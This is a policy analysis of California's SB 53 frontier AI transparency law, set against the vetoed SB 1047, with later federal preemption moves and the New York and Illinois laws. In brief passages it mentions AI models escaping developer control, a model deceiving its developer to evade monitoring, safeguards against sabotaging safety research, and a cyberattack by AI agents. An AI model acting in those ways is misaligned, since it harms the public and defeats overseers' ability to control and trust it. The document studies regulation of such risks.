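On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, kept many of the earlier bill's disclosure rules in SB 53 but left out its ban on release. The act made California the first state with a law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

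### From a computing cluster to a safety law

According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the bill was introduced on 7 January 2025. That spring, the bill dealt with whistleblowers at AI companies and with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, three weeks before the working group published its final report.

Senator Scott Wiener turned SB 53 into a safety bill in July. He announced in a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the largest companies would have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the attorney general. He based the amendments on the working group's recommendations and said they would codify promises the companies had already made, much as he had said of SB 1047.

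On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter by adding a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats and yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, judged this the strongest version of the bill. Amendments on 2 and 5 September removed the audits and narrowed much of the rest. The Assembly passed the amended bill 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to it 29 to 8 the next day.

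CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that, according to the bill's cosponsor Encode, Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments to SB 53. After the 2024 veto, Wiener had complained that he heard the governor's objections too late to act on them. The change in procedure may explain the signature as well as anything in the working group's report does, since Newsom was unlikely to veto a bill his office had helped edit.

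### What developers must publish

Most of the law concerns "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

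This definition is narrower than SB 1047's "critical harm", which started at $500 million of damage and included cyberattacks that people carried out using precise instructions from a model. The July draft of SB 53 had also covered models that "assist in a cyberattack", but the final text excludes attacks that a person directs with a model's help.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to write and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. The law doesn't set any danger thresholds or specify what a company must do when a model crosses one, but it does require the company to follow its own framework.

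This gives companies a reason to promise little. The July version of the bill required them to describe their testing and precautions "in specific detail", but the final version requires them to describe only how the developer "approaches" each subject. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers' reports contain basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The report can be part of a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a model.

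SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand the full text of a safety protocol, but SB 53 does not.

### What developers must tell the state

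A developer can use a powerful model internally without releasing it, and the public may never learn of the risks. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

The July draft would have made these assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential. The office may forward incident reports to the Legislature and other agencies, but the statute does not mention forwarding the internal-use summaries. SB 1047 required no regular report of this kind, but it would have restricted the internal use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 requires the developer only to summarize its assessments.

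Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
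- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, only deception by a model can trigger a report before anyone has been harmed. The July version of the bill also covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, and any loss of control that damaged only property. The 5 September amendments required that these events cause death or injury. If thieves copied a model but had not yet used it to hurt anyone, its developer would not have to tell the state. The 24-hour rule would not change this, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a reportable incident.

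Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that stolen weights should be a "huge, huge red flag", because the theft makes the entire model insecure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that a thief with full control of the model could train the safeguards away. Their criticism is hard to answer. SB 1047 would have required a report of a theft if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which would have excluded trivial cases without requiring that someone be harmed first. The working group had recommended starting with a narrow definition so that serious reports would not get lost, but the theft of a frontier model's weights is not a minor event.

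### Who can blow the whistle?

A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

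Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credited the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post employees' rights in the workplace.

The September amendments sharply reduced the number of people these rules protect. They removed protection for contractors, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this would leave out independent auditors and people hired to attack a model to find its flaws. Among employees, the rules cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's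 general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of dangerous conduct that is legal.

Several early supporters objected. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, told the San Francisco Public Press that it found the narrower scope "concerning". Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the compromise, saying that if too many people had these protections, some would use them unfairly, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously.

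SB 53 protects an employee who reasonably believes that there is a danger from a foreseeable risk, even if no one has been hurt yet. The same article wrongly reported that the law protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt, though Wiener correctly told the newspaper that the protection applied "before or after" the harm. The definition of a critical safety incident helps determine which employees the law covers, not what they may report. But the feared harm must be enormous, so this part of the law does not protect an employee who warns of a danger to ten people.

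### A smaller fine that is easier to incur

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The July version had a maximum of $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

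SB 1047's maximum penalties would have been at least ten times larger than SB 53's, so it could have punished a developer more severely for carelessness that led to a disaster. But its penalties for breaching safety duties would have applied only if there was harm, theft or an imminent threat. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework, even if nobody was hurt.

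SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is a penalty for breaching the disclosure rules, not compensation for deaths. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the problem when it divided the fine by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. The law leaves existing legal remedies in place, so victims could still sue the developer.

### The veto's objections, one by one

In the table below, Newsom's objection was "met" if SB 53 did what he had asked for, "sidestepped" if it made the problem matter less without solving it, and "dropped" if he signed the law with the problem still there.

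| Objection in the veto message | What SB 53 did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of where AI is heading | Followed a study that made no forecast; requires developers to report risks and incidents | Sidestepped |
| Safety methods still changing | Lets developers choose and revise their own methods, with no legal test of whether a risk is reasonable | Sidestepped |
| Federal and state risk studies unfinished | Went ahead without national standards | Dropped |
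| The law must keep pace with the technology | Yearly recommendations to the Legislature; yearly review of each safety framework | Met, but weakly |
| Size decides which models the law covers | Kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test | Dropped |
| No regard for how people use a system | Developers list intended uses, but their duties do not depend on them | Dropped |
| False sense of security for the public | Findings warn about smaller models, but the law places no duties on their developers | Dropped |

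SB 53 clearly met only one of the veto's objections. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year which models and developers the law should cover, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Even on that point, SB 1047 had gone further by letting a state agency change the compute threshold directly.

SB 53 addressed the missing trajectory analysis by requiring companies to produce the evidence for it. If large developers publish test results with each new model, researchers can begin to follow how quickly dangerous capabilities grow. Woodside called this "evidence-generating policy", the working group's phrase. In the bill's findings, the Legislature wrote that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". This was no firmer than its wording in SB 1047, although this time it could cite the working group's report and testimony from its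 own hearings.

The quality of that evidence is less certain. Each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, so results from two developers may not be comparable. The state's yearly incident reports, which also start in 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated, and they may cover few incidents because the law defines the term narrowly. The law does not require anyone to use this material to make a forecast. The closest role is the Department of Technology's, which is to advise on definitions.

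In SB 53, Newsom accepted all three of the design problems he had found in SB 1047. He could argue that this was consistent, because a disclosure law puts only a small burden on developers it covers by mistake, so its coverage can be less exact than that of a law that restricts products. That reasonably answers his objection about size, but not the one about a false sense of security, since people may take a published safety framework as proof that a model is safe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw a similar danger in existing model reports, which vary so much in detail that some models can look safer than others when they are not.

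### What SB 1047 had and SB 53 lacks

| SB 1047 | SB 53 | When the provision went |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care, with liability for breaking it | "Due care" appears only in the findings | Already absent when safety rules entered the bill in July 2025 |
| Ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk | None | Already absent in July 2025 |
| Ability to shut a model down | None | Already absent in July 2025; a weaker duty to disclose whether the developer had this ability was added that month and later removed |
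| Yearly outside audits from 2026 | None, though developers must describe any use of outside evaluators | Added in July 2025 with a 2030 start date; removed in early September |

The core of SB 1047 was a duty of reasonable care, which would have let a court judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. Under SB 53, a court can judge whether the developer published its precautions, followed them and told the truth about them. The Legislature's findings say that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but findings impose no obligations. General tort law still requires reasonable care, as supporters of SB 1047 pointed out in 2024, but it lacks that bill's list of factors for a court to consider and the attorney general's power to act before a disaster.

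Wiener left out the duty of care, the ban and the shutdown requirement before he negotiated the final text. The July bill still included audits, which the final text dropped even though the working group had stressed independent evaluation. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the sponsors matched the bill to four of the working group's recommendations, on safety practices, testing before release, incident reports and whistleblowers, but none on independent checking. The working group had described its approach as "trust but verify", and without audits the state has few ways to verify companies' conduct apart from whistleblowers and the companies' own documents.

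Nobody has explained publicly who asked for the cuts. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". The Assembly committee described the cuts as a response to opponents' concerns. One late change made the bill stricter by lowering the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50, after the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener where the higher number came from.

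### Who supported it, and who still objected

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, the company said it would have preferred a federal law, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that competition could tempt developers to cut back their voluntary safety programs, and that a common legal duty would prevent this.

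SB 53 closely matched Anthropic's earlier requests. It gives developers 15 days to report incidents, as Anthropic had wanted in August 2024. It protects fewer whistleblowers than SB 1047 and drops the audits, customer checks and early injunctions that had worried the company. However, it does not make companies share liability when a poor safety protocol contributes to a catastrophe. In August 2024, Anthropic had considered such liability the main benefit of a law, but its letter supporting SB 53 did not mention the omission.

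The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. In a joint letter, they said a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error, asked for 60 days to correct violations, and warned that hackers might steal the confidential risk summaries from the state. They also complained that the revenue test would miss small companies with dangerous models, citing DeepSeek and the working group. That was a fair point, but lawmakers had just raised the revenue threshold to satisfy the bill's opponents.

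In 2024, opponents had mainly argued that AI safety science was too young for a law, but that argument hardly appears in the parts of this letter that the committee printed. The closest remark is that researchers working on something new may disagree about which actions are risky, which would make it unclear when a whistleblower had protection. This suggests that the objection was mainly to the duties SB 53 left out, since a company can publish its test results even if the tests are poor.

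OpenAI also opposed the bill and, like the Chamber and TechNet, preferred a national policy. It asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with California's rules. The law does this only for incident reports, and only if the Office of Emergency Services decides that a federal standard is at least as strict.

### The signing message and the veto message

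In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that the working group's report on the capabilities and potential risks of frontier models gave the state "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". He did not mention SB 1047 or repeat his complaints about model size and high-risk uses.

By the time Newsom signed SB 53, the demand for a trajectory analysis had disappeared. When he convened the experts in 2024, his office said they would work on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis". California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) called their report an "empirical, science-based analysis", which was more accurate. But the change also meant that Newsom never said whether he had received the analysis whose absence had counted against SB 1047.

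In his 2024 veto message, Newsom warned that a law covering only large models could give the public a false sense of security, but in his signing message he promised that SB 53, which also covers only large models, would give Californians "greater confidence" in how companies develop them. He also wrote in 2024 that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". SB 53's penalties are clear and the attorney general can enforce them, but few people would consider $1 million severe for companies of this size.

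Newsom treated federal action differently in the two messages. In 2024 he cited unfinished federal guidance as an example of the evidence that rules should be based on. A year later he gave the absence of "national AI safety standards" as a reason for California to lead. He added that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, the Legislature should align state law with them.

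## Did waiting cost California leverage?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a year after most of SB 1047 would have. Throughout 2025, California had no law that made frontier developers publish safety frameworks or report serious incidents to the state. Supporters of SB 1047 had feared that waiting would also lose California leverage, meaning its practical ability to impose duties on developers. That leverage depends on politics, lobbying, federal law and how settled the industry's practices have become.

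In 2024 the bill's supporters predicted that companies' voluntary promises would not hold, that Congress would not act, and that the industry would grow harder to regulate. Opponents thought federal rules would be better, as OpenAI argued in a letter that August. They also thought a later bill could win wider agreement. These predictions are easier to check than predictions about catastrophe, because companies and legislatures leave a public record of what they do.

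A legislature's leverage does not necessarily shrink with time. A larger industry can spend more on lobbying, but an alarming incident or an election can strengthen the legislature's position.

### Promises without a law

The clearest case of a promise that did not last was Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which the company removed in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The change bore out Wiener's statement after the veto that voluntary commitments were not enforceable, and Anthropic's own warning in 2025 that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programs.

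The change is weaker evidence against the veto than it looks, because SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent it. Three months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can drop a commitment under SB 53 by publishing an updated policy. The group preferred the bill that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safeguards whatever a company's own policy promised.

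SB 1047 would not have preserved the pledge either. Developers could have revised their protocols under that bill too, and its limits on dangerous models applied to release and most internal use but not to training. Anthropic could have dropped a promise to pause development and still complied. But the bill would still have barred Anthropic and its American competitors from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, so a company worried about falling behind them would have lost less by being careful.

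OpenAI's policy moved closer to the law once several states had legislated. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed a frontier AI bill. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the framework as voluntary and designed to align with the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. SB 1047 might have had a similar effect a year or more earlier.

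### Seven federal moves against state laws

Supporters were right about Congress, which by early December 2026 had passed no comprehensive AI law, more than two years after opponents of SB 1047 had recommended the federal route. Meanwhile, federal officials and some members of Congress sought preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to stop states from acting on their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), its companion article *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* record most of the moves below.

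| Date | Federal move | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Preemption clause in the annual defense bill | Backers withdrew it after public opposition |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, against "onerous" state AI laws | The Justice Department formed a task force to challenge state laws |
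| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress to preempt state laws | No binding force |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act, with a three-year freeze on some state laws | The same sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

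The executive order was the most direct threat to a law like SB 53. It created a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with onerous laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. But the administration was slow to carry it out. By May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the task force existed, but the Commerce Department had not finished the evaluation meant to identify the onerous laws.

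In March the White House went further and asked Congress to adopt a framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported. States could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection. The proposal would have ruled out both SB 53 and SB 1047, since both regulate developers.

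Lawyers and analysts on different sides of the debate agreed that preempting state laws required Congress. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote that neither the president nor the FTC could do it alone. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, speaking at a May 2026 event on the case for a national standard, said that preemption authority "ultimately lies" with Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reported that Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said at the same event that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. On this view, delay shifted leverage from Washington to the states.

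Federal pressure did affect some states. Colorado acted early. In 2024 it passed a law on high-risk uses of AI, the kind of rule Newsom seemed to prefer in his veto message. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based on notices to the public. Butler's group said the new version lacked "many important safety and testing requirements".

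Nationally, Brennen (2026) counted 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell from 39 to 29. Brennen found no simple link between the decline and either party control or how much broadband money a state stood to lose. The laws' subjects shifted toward child safety and data centers, which the executive order had exempted, so federal pressure may have influenced what states regulated more than whether they regulated.

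These attempts do not show that the veto made California more vulnerable. A ten-year federal ban could have displaced SB 1047 as easily as SB 53. If a bill had been signed in 2024, California would have had legal duties in place to defend, but those duties would have had no special protection from Congress.

### Where preemption stands now

The FRONTIER Act could have favored states that legislated early. As introduced in July, Section 9(b) would have barred "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If courts read "new" as "adopted after the federal act," a state could have kept its existing rules. By then California had rules on transparency and incident reporting but did not require audits. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, so on that reading the state might have lost its chance to require audits because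 of the veto.

That danger has receded. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, published an outline of a revised version. It would set a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, so the Legislature could still pass something like SB 1047. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan's Republican coauthor, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes and that she might go ahead without him.

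The outline is not yet a full bill. Someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective, and President Trump, who signed the order against state rules, could veto the result. But at the start of December 2026, California still had the legal power to regulate frontier developers.

Even people who oppose broad preemption may not want California to regulate catastrophic AI risks. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel on 1 December at which Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, defended state laws on deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. He thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which were the subject of SB 1047. But he criticized a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He had withdrawn his own bill on safety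 protocols and whistleblowers earlier in the year and planned to reintroduce it.

### A richer industry

By 2026, the AI industry had much more money, and California depended on it more. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cited an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in venture capital tied to the industry that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, this helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Legislators who worry about driving developers away therefore have more to lose than they did in 2024.

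Several of the companies also formed super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, to help elect candidates friendly to AI, according to Built In. Others worked through trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had opposed SB 53, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and nearly all of the savings would be extra tax revenue that it expected from faster adoption of AI.

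These efforts had mixed results. The Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state laws almost unanimously. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. The industry did better in California. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after technology companies lobbied against it. Wiener's office never said who had asked for which cuts.

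Lobbying had also weakened SB 1047 in August 2024, before the veto. The later cuts show that the industry could still soften a bill in 2025, but they don't show that the veto increased its influence.

Opponents were partly right that a later bill could win wider agreement. The Assembly passed SB 53 by a much wider margin than SB 1047, though the final Senate votes were almost the same. Anthropic, which had cautiously approved of SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. But some of this agreement came because SB 53 required less of developers. A bill without a release ban or a duty of care would probably have attracted more votes in 2024 too.

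### The liability law that stalled

Jonathan Mehta Stein and David Evan Harris, who both worked with a California initiative on technology and democracy, argued in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025) that Newsom had used the working group to stall liability law. The group's report contained no substantive discussion of liability. It also came out more than halfway through the 2025 legislative session, so they expected no serious liability bill until 2026 at the earliest. Worse, in their view, lawmakers might conclude that Newsom would veto any such bill.

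Like Casper and colleagues, they drew a comparison with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. But they allowed that Newsom might have stifled the effort "intentionally or not", which is a weaker charge.

Their prediction held up for frontier AI in California, since SB 53 left out the duty of reasonable care. But a lack of time does not explain the omission. Wiener added publication and incident-reporting duties to the bill three weeks after the report appeared, so he could still have added liability. He already knew from the veto what Newsom would reject, and he could draw on the report for measures that Newsom could hardly call unscientific.

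Because of the delay, California went at least two years without what SB 1047 would have added to tort law, but injured people could already sue AI developers under existing law. Stein and Harris therefore overstated the loss when they wrote that other industries faced this kind of accountability "but not AI".

New York followed a similar path. In 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Mondaq's summary of the duties the two states' laws share lists no ban on release.

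This is some of the best evidence for the supporters' fear. New York had passed a bill much closer to SB 1047, then moved toward California's weaker law. If SB 1047 had been law, New York's governor might have found it harder to insist on a weaker bill. Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw an advantage in the outcome, because two matching laws avoid the patchwork that companies complained about. Matching laws may also be easier to defend against preemption, even if each is weaker.

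### Illinois required the audits

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. California had dropped this requirement. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. OpenAI endorsed it as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", though the company had opposed both of Wiener's bills.

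The Illinois law uses SB 53's compute and revenue tests to determine which developers it covers. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have, while SB 53 allows 15 days. The audits and most other duties start in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. SB 1047's audits would have started two years earlier.

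Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, while auditors under SB 1047 would have checked whether it complied with the statute, including its standard of reasonable care. The Illinois audit is easier to carry out, but a developer with a vague framework can pass it with little effort.

The Illinois law is evidence against the simple claim that waiting cost California leverage. Within two years of the veto, Illinois had enacted one of SB 1047's most disputed requirements with the support of a leading opponent of the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (February 2026) reported that Wiener thought audits could come back under California's next governor. If he was right, Newsom's views had been a larger obstacle to audits than the industry's growth.

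### What did OpenAI want by September 2026?

In Congress, meanwhile, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 defined catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as California's SB 53. It would have required audits every six months and allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both provisions went beyond SB 53.

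In exchange, the draft would have stopped states for three years from legislating on how developers build AI systems. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

OpenAI published its own federal proposal that week. The company wanted a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

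OpenAI had already preferred federal rules in 2024. It was now also willing to take their content from state laws, including audits, which suggests that the states had gained influence by legislating. A national law would also spare the company from following several sets of rules and, depending on how Congress wrote it, could block stricter ones. A company can consistently ask for both mandatory rules and no further state rules.

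Later that month the White House offered something much weaker. On 29 September 2026, two years to the day after the veto, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It is voluntary, like the earlier White House commitments that opponents of SB 1047 had cited as a reason to leave AI regulation to the federal government.

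### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 led to its first public dispute within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's own safety framework called for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research if the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the model had reached that risk level but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

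OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. The attorney general's office would say only that it was committed to enforcing state law, according to Fortune.

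Before 2026, an outside group could have complained about the same wording, but OpenAI would have had no legal duty to follow it. Under SB 53, the meaning of that wording is a legal question. The dispute also exposed a weakness in the law, because companies write the frameworks they must obey, and unclear wording makes a violation harder to prove. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

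Carnegie's study of the law, for which Scott Singer was lead writer, came out in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which Singer coauthored, called SB 53 "a critical first step" and credited it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws, but described California as still at the beginning of implementation. The state had yet to settle basic choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how to sort through incident reports. The paper also said California needed to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

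Several people involved in the study had a stake in its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had co-led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic. Another coauthor moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, who had criticized SB 1047, was on the study's advisory group and now works at OpenAI. They know the law well, but their support for an approach that some of them had designed is unsurprising.

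John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, compared the three state laws. It also supported starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Bailey's reasoning favors SB 53 over SB 1047's stricter duties, but it does not justify waiting until 2025 to require transparency, since AI was also changing quickly in 2024.

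Neither study's approval proves that the new laws have reduced risk. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53, and the state's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027. Even good reporting may leave gaps. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, pointed out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep.

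In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under older laws over a July cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum fine. OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

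California had those legal tools before the veto and kept them afterward. Their value against a frontier developer is uncertain because no court has ruled yet. Bonta also said that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered his office's detailed questions. He is a party to the case, but if he is right, a year of mandatory transparency had not given the state the information it needed. SB 1047 would have let him demand a developer's full safety protocol without first opening an investigation.

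### The California nobody observed

We can't measure how waiting affected California's leverage because we don't know what would have happened if Newsom had signed SB 1047. The law might have survived and spread to other states, or a court might have blocked part of it. Companies facing a release ban would also have had a stronger reason to fight for the ten-year federal moratorium. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium makes it unlikely that they would have won, but no state had a frontier safety law in force when senators voted.

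Some of the largest changes also had causes unrelated to the veto. Bullock dated a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Federal officials who had mostly tried to block state safety laws began to take national security risks from AI more seriously. By May they were considering a rule requiring government clearance before companies released certain models, and one White House adviser compared it to the federal review of new drugs. Illinois lawmakers passed their bill that month, and OpenAI published its federal proposal in June. Mythos would presumably have caused the same alarm if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

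The election also had its own causes. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cited, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The backlash against data centers came partly from electricity prices, which a California safety law would have done little to change. Newsom's delay will look less damaging if the new Congress passes a federal floor than it would have if Congress had banned state laws in 2025, but he could not have known in 2024 which would happen.

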